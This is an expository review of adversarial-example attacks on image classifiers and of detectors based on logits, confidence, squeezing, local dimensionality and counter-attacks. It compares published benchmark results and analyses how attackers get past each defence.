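Carlini and Wagner's original comparison gave their attack far more steps than its rivals. Cinà and colleagues designed AttackBench to remove that kind of advantage. It allows each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes combined, which is enough for a typical attack to take 1,000 steps. The full Carlini-Wagner attack takes up to 200,000 steps, so Cinà and colleagues shortened it to fit.

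They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, all in untargeted mode. To score an attack, they first took the smallest distortion that any attack had found for each image. These distances define an ideal attack. The score then compares the areas under two curves of accuracy against budget:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Here $\rho$ is the model's accuracy on clean images, $\epsilon_0$ is the budget at which the ideal attack reduces accuracy to zero, and $A$ and $A^*$ are the areas for the tested and ideal attacks up to that budget. Suppose the ideal attack needs a distance of 0.5 for half of the images and 1 for the rest. An attack that always needs a 10% larger distance scores 90%. The ideal is only the best result among the tested attacks, so a score of 100% wouldn't prove that no smaller change exists.

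For L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, DDN and APGD shared the top score of 92.9%. Averaging the published results for the five models gives 81.8% for the best Carlini-Wagner implementation, the one in AdvLib. That puts it ninth of 15 attacks when the best implementation represents each attack. The results for each model show where it lost ground:

| CIFAR-10 model | Carlini-Wagner in AdvLib | Range across five Carlini-Wagner implementations | DDN in Foolbox |
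|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.0% | 65.3–96.0% | 98.0% |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 94.4% | 68.8–95.5% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 81.3% | 44.8–95.2% | 97.9% |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 79.0% | 58.0–79.0% | 83.2% |
| Certified defence | 58.2% | 44.0–60.3% | 88.7% |

On the undefended model, the shortened Carlini-Wagner attack comes within two percentage points of DDN. The gap is widest on the certified defence, where the AdvLib version also failed to find any adversarial example for 11.9% of images. The two runs on the undefended model took almost the same time, 261.5 and 262.3 seconds, because each step takes about as long in either attack. DDN's speed advantage comes from needing fewer steps.

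The choice of library mattered as much as the choice of attack. On the model trained for unseen attacks, an attack with the same name in both libraries scored 95.2% in its CleverHans version and 44.8% in its Torchattacks version.

The Carlini-Wagner attack was among the five worst performers in the L-infinity norm on CIFAR-10, scoring 62.5% in 2,314 seconds. The best attack, a targeted form of APGD, scored 97.6% in 626 seconds. No Carlini-Wagner implementation made the top five for any norm on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. EAD, which also penalises distance, came fifth in L1 on both datasets. σ-zero ranked first in L0 by a clear margin, with 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet.

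Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the leading attacks normalise or project their gradients, so the size of the gradient doesn't determine the size of the step. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size. The original Carlini-Wagner attack relies on Adam to even out its steps, and its gradient changes whenever the search changes $c$. These results don't show exactly why the attack scored lower, but they fit the earlier finding that the search for $c$ uses many steps.

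The loss made a large difference for APGD on ImageNet, where the AdvLib version scored 95.9% in L2 and the original code scored 36.2%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, while the original had used cross-entropy. Other differences in the code could also have contributed.

AttackBench measures how efficiently attacks find small changes, so it is little help in judging the value of $\kappa$. DDN has no confidence parameter, and an attacker who needs a margin of 40 can't get it by running DDN for longer. Replacing its test for a wrong label with a test for a margin of at least 40 would probably work, since DDN would then lengthen the change when the margin is below 40 and shorten it otherwise. In the linear example, the length would settle near 2.5.

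### How many images survive the strongest tests

RobustBench, which publicly ranks defended classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Its best-known ranking covers CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, which lets each pixel value change by up to eight grey levels. In a copy from about 2024 on Carlini's website, the leading model had a robust accuracy of 71.07%, compared with 93.27% on unchanged images. The runner-up had a robust accuracy of 70.69%. Both had trained on an additional 50 million synthetic images. Newer models may have passed them.

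AutoAttack changed the leading model's label for about 22% of the test images. An image with a margin of 0.01 counts the same toward that figure as one with a margin of 30.

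## Rejecting inputs by their logits or confidence

A defender can check the logits to tell a barely misclassified image from one far past the decision boundary. Some defences reject images whose logits are higher than those of any genuine image. Others reject images that the classifier labels with low confidence.

### Over-optimised adversarial examples

Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, used the term "over-optimised" for adversarial examples that an attacker keeps changing after the wrong label's probability has already reached 1. They turned a photograph of an arctic fox into three images that ResNet-50 labelled "radio". Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, gave the approximate logits:

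| Image | Label | Highest logit | Second-highest logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | arctic fox | 20 | 5 | 0.99 |
| Changed | radio | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Changed further | radio | 500 | 12 | 1 |
| Changed further still | radio | 4,000 | 40 | 1 |

Genuine photographs have much lower logits. The highest logit for any image in ImageNet's validation set was about 52, and the highest for the class "radio" was about 23. Yet all three changed images have a probability of 1 after rounding. The probabilities therefore don't show how far the attack went, which Ozbulak and colleagues call the masking effect of the softmax.

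The attack behind these images raised the logit of "radio" at every step, with no penalty on distortion. Ozbulak and colleagues (2018) wrote that adding a distance penalty would not change the logits. That can't be true of a Carlini-Wagner attack that runs to convergence, because it settles at a margin of $\kappa$. The figure of 4,000 is therefore better evidence of what the network can output than of where a typical attack stops.

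In the 2019 paper, Ozbulak and colleagues also followed 1,000 adversarial examples on ResNet-50 for 100 steps, using the iterative gradient sign method and the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack with $\kappa = 40$. With both attacks, the average probability reached 1 after a few steps, while the highest logit kept rising. The logit rose less with the sign method, which they attribute to the sign discarding the differences in gradient between pixels.

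A $\kappa$ of 40 should eventually stop this rise. If the runner-up's logit is about 10, as in the first "radio" image, a margin of 40 puts the highest logit at about 50. That is far above the maximum for "radio" on genuine images, but below the 52 that one genuine image of another class reached. So even a $\kappa$ that researchers regard as high-confidence may produce logits that are unusual for some classes and ordinary for others.

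Continuing to optimise an adversarial example after its predicted probability reaches 1 can still help an attacker fool other networks. In the 2018 experiments, Ozbulak and colleagues made adversarial examples on AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and tested them on the other two networks. The probability on the original network soon stopped changing, but more of the examples fooled the other networks as the logits rose. Ozbulak and colleagues removed every example that hadn't transferred after 500 steps, so the experiments don't give an overall success rate.

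They also showed that a high logit can come with a low probability. An attack that raised the logits of two wrong classes together kept the top probability near 0.6, even as the images transferred more often to other networks. If only those two classes compete, a probability of 0.6 means their logits differ by only about 0.4. A defender who took low confidence as a sign of a weak attack would misjudge these images.

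Ozbulak and colleagues compared this two-class method to the Carlini-Wagner attack, but the two are only slightly similar. The Carlini-Wagner loss decreases as the runner-up's logit falls, whereas their method deliberately raises that logit.

### A logit ceiling for each class

The detector in the 2019 paper sets a maximum for the highest logit. For each class, it uses the logits of correctly classified training images to calculate

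$$T = Q_3 + k\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

A quarter of the logits lie below $Q_1$ and a quarter lie above $Q_3$. The interquartile range is $Q_3 - Q_1$. The detector rejects an image if its highest logit exceeds the predicted class's threshold $T$.

Suppose the middle half of a class's logits lies between 15 and 20. With $k = 3.9$, the ceiling is $20 + 3.9 \times 5 = 39.5$. The detector rejects an image with a logit of 100 and accepts one with a logit of 30, whether or not the image is adversarial.

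Statisticians traditionally use $k = 1.5$ to mark mild outliers and $k = 3$ to mark extreme ones. Ozbulak and colleagues tried several values and looked for the smallest $k$ that rejected no genuine image in the training or test set. The table gives the false-alarm rates. Its last column gives their measure of how much of the adversarial "space" the detector covers with that smallest $k$.

| Dataset and network | False alarms, $k = 1.5$ | $k = 3$ | $k = 4$ | Smallest $k$ without false alarms | Space covered |
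|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 2.2 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, extended LeNet-5 | 1.7% | 0.07% | 0.01% | 4.9 | 68% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 0.004% | 4.6 | 75% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.7% | 0.009% | 0% | 3.9 | 79% |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 1.2% | 0.07% | 0.001% | 4.9 | 89% |

The false-alarm rates support using quartiles rather than a method that assumes a normal distribution. If the logits were normally distributed, $k = 1.5$ would reject 0.35% of genuine images and $k = 3$ about 0.0001%. The rates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are much higher, so very high logits are more common among genuine images than they would be under that assumption.

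Ozbulak and colleagues chose the smallest $k$ after looking at the test images, so it gives no false alarms on those images by construction. New images could still exceed the ceiling, though the rates at $k = 3$ and $k = 4$ suggest that this would be rare. The detector also needs very little computation, with one pass through the training set to calculate the ceilings and then one comparison per image.

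### What "space covered" measures

The coverage figures look like detection rates, and the caption in the 2019 paper describes them as the approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected. The formula measures something else:

$$D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{c=1}^{M}\frac{g_c - T_c}{g_c}$$

Here $M$ is the number of classes, $T_c$ is the ceiling for class $c$, and $g_c$ is the highest logit that any adversarial example reached for that class. $D$ is therefore the part of the logit range above the ceiling, averaged over classes. It depends on only one adversarial example per class.

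With the same ceiling of 39.5, if 499 adversarial examples have a logit of 30 and one has a logit of 4,000, the formula gives 99%, although the detector catches only one of the 500. If all 500 have a logit of 50, the detector catches every one, but the formula gives 21%. An attacker can also raise the coverage without any change to the detector by pushing a single image further, which increases $g_c$.

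For ResNet-50, 79% coverage means that the ceiling averaged 21% of the highest adversarial logit. With a ceiling of 50, the highest logit would be about 240. The "radio" image with a logit of 4,000 was probably an extreme case even among the images that Ozbulak and colleagues made to produce high logits.

To find these maxima, they generated 500 adversarial examples for each of ten classes per dataset, using the iterative gradient sign method and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack produced the higher logits on all three datasets. The highest logit was about 7 times larger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and about 200 times larger on ImageNet.

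Ozbulak and colleagues attribute this growth to image resolution. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument gives a reason to expect it, because the effects of a small change to every pixel add up over more values in a larger image. A ResNet-50 input image has 192 times as many values as an MNIST digit, close to the 200-fold rise in the logit. But a CIFAR-10 image has only 3.9 times as many, so resolution alone doesn't explain its 7-fold rise. Each dataset also had its own network with its own logit scale, and VGG-16 and ResNet-50 differ in coverage even though both use 224 by 224 pixel images.

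The experiment shows that attacks can push logits far outside the range of genuine inputs, and that they can go further outside it on ImageNet. It doesn't measure what share of ordinary adversarial examples the detector catches. That share should be low for minimum-norm attacks, since they can succeed without pushing any logit above its usual range.

Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker who knows about the detector can evade it by limiting the logits. They considered it unfair to the defender to assume such knowledge, and proposed the ceiling only as a first filter that takes little computation, to be used before a more complex defence.

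Evading the filter can make the attack less visible. In the earlier linear example, lowering $\kappa$ from 40 to 10 reduces the distortion from 2.5 to 1. A white-box attacker loses nothing by accepting a smaller margin, so the ceiling mainly hinders an attacker who needs a large margin for the image to transfer to another model.

### SafetyNet and the cost of high confidence

Requiring a minimum confidence rejects images just past the decision boundary, which the ceiling lets through. If this is the only rule, an attacker can easily evade it by raising $\kappa$ a little, so it helps only if the extra confidence makes the image easier to detect in some other way.

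*SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) adds a detector to an ordinary classifier. The detector reduces the output of each unit in a late layer to one of two or four levels, and a support vector machine compares the resulting code with codes from earlier examples. Lu and colleagues expected adversarial images to produce unusual codes, and reported that the codes were more abnormal when the classifier was more confident in the wrong label.

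Lu and colleagues found DeepFool's barely misclassified images hard to detect. They said that running the attack for longer would raise the classifier's confidence but also make the image much easier to detect.

Stronger attacks were also easier to detect in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), which tested a different detector on a ResNet-18 classifier for CIFAR-10. The detector's AUROC is the probability that it ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random genuine one. It was 0.982 for PGD and 0.972 for AutoAttack, but only 0.880 for the fast gradient sign method and 0.888 for Square Attack. The attacks also change the image in different ways, so confidence may not be the reason.

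In SafetyNet's experiments, adversarial images did not always have lower confidence than genuine ones. Lu and colleagues ran attacks that tried to fool the classifier and the detector together. On CIFAR-10, the resulting images had an average confidence between 69% and 75%, compared with 95% for genuine images. But when they attacked an earlier detector, a small neural network attached to the classifier, two of the four attacks produced images with an average confidence of about 96%. After the defender added a minimum confidence, those two attacks still succeeded about 12% and 20% of the time.

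High confidence therefore doesn't always reveal an adversarial image. The difference may come from how hard each detector is to optimise against. The small network has useful gradients, whereas SafetyNet rounds its inputs to a few levels and its support vector machine has almost no gradient in most places. Lu and colleagues call this a form of gradient obfuscation. Defensive distillation also seemed strong while it kept attackers from getting gradients, so low confidence under these attacks may partly result from a poor search for adversarial examples.

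### Training a classifier to be unsure

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) introduces CCAT, which changes the classifier to make a minimum confidence harder for adversarial examples to reach. It addresses a weakness in ordinary adversarial training, which teaches a network to give the correct label with full confidence everywhere within the attack budget. That training does not constrain the network's behaviour beyond the budget, and attackers often find confident errors just outside it.

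CCAT instead teaches the network to become less confident as an adversarial change grows. Half of each training batch consists of clean images. For the other half, PGD searches within the budget $\epsilon$ for the change $\delta$ that gives some wrong class the highest probability. The training target for the changed image is

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda\, e_y + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}}{C}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{10}$$

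where $e_y$ puts all the probability on the correct class and $\mathbf{1}/C$ spreads it evenly over the $C$ classes. With ten classes, the target probability of the correct class is 1 for a clean image, 0.64 when the change is 5% of the budget, 0.41 at 10% and about 0.10 at half the budget. Stutz and colleagues hoped that the network would also be unsure about larger changes and other kinds of attack.

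They also gave a small theoretical example in which two inputs from different classes lie exactly $\epsilon$ apart and occur with probabilities $p_0$ and $1-p_0$. Ordinary adversarial training trains the network to give both labels with full confidence in the same places, so the network must misclassify the rarer input. CCAT can label both correctly because its target at a distance of $\epsilon$ is an even split between the two labels.

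At test time, the classifier rejects images below a confidence threshold. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that it rejected at most 1% of correctly classified clean images, without using any adversarial ones. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the threshold was about 0.6. With ten classes, that confidence corresponds to a margin between 0.4 and 2.6, depending on how the remaining probability is divided. An ordinary attack could easily reach such a margin on an undefended network, so CCAT depends on its training to prevent attacks from reaching it.

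### Attacks that maximise confidence

Standard PGD lowers the probability of the correct class, which doesn't necessarily raise any one wrong class above the threshold. Stutz and colleagues therefore used attacks that maximise the highest wrong-class probability. Their version of PGD kept a step only if it raised this probability, and otherwise reduced the step size. It ran for 1,000 iterations, once from the original image and ten times from random starting points.

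The evaluation combined seven attacks and, for each image, used the most confident error that any of them found. All three classifiers could reject images by confidence, and the table gives the error rate on the images that passed the threshold. The first row for each dataset uses the attack budget from training.

| Dataset and attack budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
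| MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | 100% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| MNIST, L-infinity 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 11.9% |
| MNIST, L2 3 | 100% | 81.5% | 0.3% |
| SVHN, L-infinity 0.03 | 99.9% | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| SVHN, L-infinity 0.06 | 100% | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| SVHN, L2 2 | 100% | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.03 | 100% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.06 | 100% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 2 | 100% | 98.4% | 52.2% |

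A confidence threshold was practically useless on ordinarily trained classifiers. CCAT's advantage over adversarial training was largest against attacks that neither method had seen in training, especially in the L2 norm. On CIFAR-10, CCAT was slightly worse than adversarial training against the attack used in training, and barely better when that attack's budget doubled. Before any rejection, its error on clean CIFAR-10 images was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training and 8.3% for ordinary training.

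An evaluation with few attacks would have made CCAT look much more robust than it was. On SVHN, the most successful single run against CCAT caused an error of 23.6%, but all the runs together caused 39.1%. Against adversarial training, the most successful run caused 52.1%, close to the combined 56.0%.

*New CleverHans Feature* recommends that an attacker who knows the threshold spend limited computing time on images whose wrong label has not yet passed it. Raising the confidence of an image that already passes does not help the attacker.

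### Later tests of CCAT

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) retested CCAT with a larger collection of attacks in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*. On CIFAR-10, CCAT had an error of 72.3%, compared with 50.0% for adversarial training with a confidence threshold. On SVHN, the two were almost equal, at 54.7% and 53.9%. On MNIST, CCAT still did much better when the budget rose to 0.4, with an error of 24.5% against 100%.

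Chen and colleagues attribute CCAT's poorer results to their stronger attacks. The SVHN results support this best, since CCAT's error was about 16 percentage points higher than in the original evaluation. On CIFAR-10, CCAT's error rose by only 4 points, and most of the new gap between CCAT and adversarial training came from a better result for adversarial training. The two evaluations aren't exactly comparable, because Chen and colleagues let the threshold reject 5% of correctly classified clean images on these datasets and counted those rejections as errors.

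*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) gives a reason why CCAT might fail. CCAT's training target controls the probability of the correct class, but the test-time rule uses the highest probability of any class. When an image is misclassified, that probability belongs to a wrong class and may not follow the pattern from training. The paper also describes plain confidence as a simple but good rejection rule for adversarially trained models.

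Rejection also has a drawback that the error rates don't measure. If a car's vision system rejects a slightly changed speed-limit sign, someone may have to intervene. Chen and colleagues found that for 99.3% of MNIST test images, an attacker could make CCAT reject the image by changing each pixel by at most 0.02, or about five grey levels.

This result is unsurprising given CCAT's training target, which falls below 0.6 once the change exceeds about 6% of the training budget, or 0.017 for a budget of 0.3. If the MNIST threshold was similar to the one for SVHN, CCAT did roughly what it was trained to do. An attacker who only wants to stop the classifier from answering can exploit this behaviour.

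Chen and colleagues' own defence rejects images close to the decision boundary instead of images classified with low confidence. It reduced the CIFAR-10 error to about 43% when rejecting changed images carried no penalty.

Work from 2026 still treats confidence as unreliable under attack. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that many detectors that seem to work against fixed attacks fail once the attacker knows about them, and calls for testing with an adaptive attack as well as a standard one. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) combines adversarial training with rejecting uncertain predictions, and uses AutoAttack as its main robustness test. AutoAttack tries to cause wrong labels but doesn't try to get them past an uncertainty threshold, so an attack that did both could do more damage.

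A threshold may also stop working when the defender retrains the model. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) examines a different kind of classifier, which scores how well an input matches stored categories. After adversarial training on selected examples, a better match no longer necessarily meant a more reliable label. A rejection rule based on the old match scores therefore needs retesting.

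### The band between the two limits

A defender can use a minimum confidence and a logit ceiling together. The attacker then has to produce a wrong label that is confident enough to pass the first test, with logits low enough to pass the second. SafetyNet's confidence rule shows how low the lower limit can be. It compares the two highest probabilities, and their ratio depends only on the margin:

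$$\frac{p_{(2)}}{p_{(1)}} = e^{-m}$$

Lu and colleagues rejected images when the ratio of the second-highest class probability to the highest was above 0.25 on CIFAR-10 or 0.5 on ImageNet. The attacker therefore needs a gap between the top two logits of at least 1.39 on CIFAR-10 or 0.69 on ImageNet. Even these small margins led to the rejection of 7.2% of genuine CIFAR-10 images and 11.0% of genuine ImageNet images, so requiring much larger ones would reject too many genuine images.

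In the linear example, suppose the defender accepts margins from 1.4 to 25. A change of length 0.57 reaches the lower limit and one of 1.75 the upper, so the attacker can use any length in between. With $\kappa = 10$, the Carlini-Wagner attack produces a margin of 10, which is within the accepted range and equal to the correct class's lead in the original image.

That last case shows why the band can't be very narrow. A rule based only on the margin can't reject the adversarial image and accept the original when both have the same margin. The band has to be wide enough to include every genuine image the defender wants to accept. Separate limits for each class help where classes have different typical logits, but the attacker can aim for the typical range of the target class.

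A fixed-budget attack is less precise because it may push an image past the upper limit. In the linear example, PGD with a budget of 2 ends above the limit of 25, but with small enough steps it passes through the band on the way. An attacker who saves the intermediate images can return one that falls inside the band.

*ML-LOO* (2019), a paper about another detector, describes a Carlini-Wagner attack that picks $\kappa$ for each image at random from the odd numbers between 1 and 29, so that the adversarial images have confidence levels comparable with those of the originals. It also includes attacks at $\kappa = 0$ and $\kappa = 50$. Simple limits on confidence should have the most trouble with the random setting, because its images fall in the same confidence range as most genuine images.

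SafetyNet provides the closest available measurement of how well two limits work together, although its detector checks activation patterns instead of capping the logits. Each attack tried to fool both the classifier and the detector, and the table shows the percentage that produced a wrong label and escaped rejection.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, detector alone | CIFAR-10, with minimum confidence | ImageNet, detector alone | ImageNet, with minimum confidence |
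|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 19.7% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 23.2% |
| L2 | 18.7% | 7.3% | 26.4% | 15.1% |
| Fast gradient sign | 6.9% | 3.4% | 13.0% | 8.3% |
| DeepFool | 22.0% | 8.3% | 45.3% | 2.3% |
| DeepFool, label outside the original top five | not tested | not tested | 30.1% | 15.5% |

The minimum confidence at least halved the success of every attack on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the reduction ranged from almost nothing for the L0 attack to about 95% for DeepFool. The L0 images averaged 77% confidence, close to the 82% for genuine images, so few of them fell below the minimum. DeepFool's images averaged only 44%.

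These figures probably underestimate what a determined attacker could do. DeepFool's average probability ratio on ImageNet was 0.77, well above the permitted 0.5, which suggests that the attack was not designed to satisfy the confidence rule. Pushing the images slightly further past the decision boundary could have let many of them through, provided that the activation detector still accepted them.

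Whether there is an upper limit also depends on the score. Some defences use the energy score, $-\log\sum_i e^{z_i}$, and reject inputs with unusually high energy. An image with a top logit of 4,000 has an energy of about −4,000, so it would pass this check more easily than any genuine image. A lower limit on energy would catch this image, but the attacker could again stop before reaching it. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that energy and the highest softmax probability may both miss adversarial inputs with confident wrong labels.

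## Detectors that rely on closeness to the decision boundary

A logit ceiling misses adversarial examples that stop just past the decision boundary. Because these images are still close to the correct class, a little noise, a blur, coarser pixel values or a second attack will often restore the correct label. A genuine image usually lies further from the boundary and keeps its label. Several detectors disturb each image in ways like these and compare the classifier's outputs before and after.

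An attacker can remove this weakness by raising $\kappa$, even without knowing that there is a detector. The $\kappa$ that it takes depends on the disturbance. Take the linear example, where the correct class leads by 10 logits and each unit of distance changes the margin by 20, and suppose the defender can use three tests:

- random noise that shifts the margin by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1 logit
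- a blur that leaves the original's lead at 10 but removes two-thirds of the adversarial change's effect on the margin
- a measurement of the distance to the boundary

| Image | Distortion | Noisy copies whose label flips | Lead of the predicted class after the blur | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0% | 10 | 0.5 |
| $\kappa = 0.1$ | 0.505 | 46% | −6.6 | 0.005 |
| $\kappa = 3$ | 0.65 | 0.1% | −5.7 | 0.15 |
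| $\kappa = 10$ | 1.0 | 0% | −3.3 | 0.5 |
| $\kappa = 20$ | 1.5 | 0% | 0 | 1.0 |
| $\kappa = 40$ | 2.5 | 0% | 6.7 | 2.0 |

With $\kappa = 3$, the adversarial image evades the noise test but is still suspiciously close to the decision boundary. At $\kappa = 10$, it is exactly as far from the boundary as the original image. The blur test takes the largest $\kappa$ to evade because blurring removes part of the adversarial change.

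### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing simplifies an image and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) proposed two simplifications. The first rounds the pixels to fewer levels. With only two levels, every pixel of an MNIST digit becomes black or white, so a change of 0.13 to a black pixel disappears. The second replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. If an attack turns one pixel grey in a window of four black pixels, the median is still black.

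The median filter worked very well against the standard Carlini-Wagner attacks. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, ran all three attacks on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used the default settings of Carlini's code, where $\kappa$ is zero, except that they reduced the L2 attack to 1,000 steps. Without the filter, nearly every targeted attack succeeded. The table shows how many still succeeded after a 2 × 2 median filter.

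| Dataset | L2 | L-infinity | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.2% | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.3% | 3.7% | 2.8% |

The filter lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.5% to 99.4% on MNIST and from 78.3% to 73.0% on CIFAR-10. A filtered targeted example can miss its target and still be misclassified. On CIFAR-10, the classifier labelled between 67% and 70% of the filtered targeted examples correctly, close to the 73% for filtered clean images.

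To detect attacks, Xu and colleagues compared the softmax probabilities $g$ before and after the filter:

$$\text{score}(x) = \|g(x) - g(\text{squeeze}(x))\|_1$$

The score lies between 0 and 2. Xu and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on one half of a balanced set of 12,000 images and tested it on the other half. On MNIST, the detector caught 99.3% of the adversarial images and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95.3% but wrongly flagged 20.3% of the clean images, which they blamed on an inaccurate classifier. At these CIFAR-10 rates, if one image in a hundred were adversarial, fewer than 5% of the flagged images would be adversarial.

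Xu and colleagues noted that Carlini-Wagner attacks are easy to remove by squeezing partly because they change the image so little. The score can also miss confident adversarial images, because the softmax gives probabilities close to 1 at any large margin. Suppose the filter always lowers an adversarial image's margin by 10 in a two-class problem. An image that drops from 5 to −5 scores 1.97, but one that drops from 15 to 5 scores 0.013, far below the MNIST threshold of 0.115. A confident adversarial image escapes detection at that threshold if a margin of at least about 2.8 remains after filtering, and at the CIFAR-10 threshold of 0.742 if at least about 0.5 remains.

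The attacker therefore only needs an image misclassified by a wide enough margin to stay misclassified after the filter alters it. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, confirmed that increasing the strength of existing attacks was enough to get past a detector that combined several squeezers. The attacks succeeded on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 with little visible distortion.

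*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that combining the two squeezers gave 99.74% accuracy in an early test on equal numbers of clean and adversarial examples, but the adversarial examples were generated with the fast gradient sign method and JSMA. The paper then defeated the combination with an attack designed to account for it.

### The log-odds test under noise

*Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (Rottmann, Maag and colleagues, 2020) cites many earlier works that found attacked images less robust than clean ones to random noise, which is a simpler disturbance than a filter.

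The log-odds test, which Roth and colleagues published in 2019, uses noise without waiting for the label to flip. The log-odds of two classes are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which equals the difference between their logits. If the classifier predicts class $y$, the test adds noise $\eta$ and records how the log-odds of each other class $z$ change:

$$g_z(x, \eta) = \big(Z_z(x+\eta) - Z_y(x+\eta)\big) - \big(Z_z(x) - Z_y(x)\big)$$

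The test averages this change over many random draws, subtracts the average for clean images with the same pair of classes, and divides by the standard deviation for those clean images. If the result for any class $z$ is unusually high, the test flags the image. The class with the largest rise is also a good guess at the correct label.

This statistic depends on more than closeness to the boundary. In a linear classifier, noise raises the log-odds as often as it lowers them, so the average change is zero at every margin. The test can work only because real networks are nonlinear, and noise around many adversarial images tends to shift the log-odds towards the original class. Log-odds don't saturate as probabilities do, so a margin of 40 doesn't hide this shift. A high-confidence image evades the test only if the network also curves differently around it, so the linear example can't be used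 to predict how large $\kappa$ must be.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) compares an image with its neighbours instead of disturbing it. Ma and colleagues observed that the LID of a network's hidden-layer outputs differs between genuine and adversarial images. The usual estimate uses the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ from an image to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

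$$\text{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

In a space of dimension $D$, the number of evenly spread points within a distance $r$ grows as $r^D$, so when $D$ is large, almost all neighbours are nearly as far away as the furthest one. Four neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 give an LID of about 3.5, while distances of 0.9, 0.95, 0.97 and 1 give about 21.

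An adversarial image near the boundary may fall between the clusters that the classes form in a hidden layer, where its neighbours lie in many directions at similar distances. The detector calculates local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at several layers and trains a simple classifier on the results. Unlike a fixed test for label flips, this classifier is trained on adversarial examples, so how confidently the network misclassifies them affects what it learns.

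*ML-LOO*, the detector paper whose attacks with varied $\kappa$ appeared in the previous section, reports that LID caught 98% of standard Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false-alarm rate. But it also reports that Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) and, separately, Athalye and colleagues (2018) found that LID fails when the confidence of the examples varies.

### Attacking the image a second time

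A counter-attack detector runs its own attack on every incoming image and measures how far the image has to move before its label changes. If the distance is very short, someone has probably attacked the image already. Rottmann and colleagues took this idea from earlier experiments and proved that it works for the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack under certain conditions.

Their proof applies to networks with ReLU units, which output either zero or their input. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and its logits are linear within each. The argument runs as follows:

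1. With $\kappa = 0$, only the distance term has a gradient inside the wrong class's region, so the attack can't come to rest there.
2. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the attack converges to a resting point. A successful attack must therefore converge to a point $x^*$ on the decision boundary.
3. If the first attack stops within a small distance $\epsilon$ of $x^*$, a counter-attack with small enough steps and a large enough trade-off constant never gets further than $3\epsilon$ from $x^*$. It therefore moves the image by at most $4\epsilon$.
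4. As the first attack runs longer, $\epsilon$ approaches zero, while genuine images keep their distance from the boundary. The detector's AUROC approaches 1, so it separates the two groups perfectly in the limit.

Step 3 also requires that the gradients inside the flat-sided regions aren't zero and that the counter-attack starts close enough to $x^*$.

The detector did almost as well in practice as in theory. Rottmann and colleagues tested it on 5,000 attacked and 5,000 unattacked CIFAR-10 images, with 1,000 iterations for each attack. When the attacker and the detector both used L2 attacks, the AUROC was 99.13%. At one threshold, the detector caught 96.3% of the attacked images and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the unattacked ones. On 500 attacked and 500 unattacked ImageNet images, the AUROC was 96.04%.

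The two attacks didn't have to use the same norm. The best result, 99.73%, came from an L0 counter-attack against L-infinity examples on ImageNet. The counter-attack can also restore an image's original class, as it did for 4,997 of the 5,000 L2 examples on CIFAR-10. Its main drawback is that the defender has to run a complete attack on every image.

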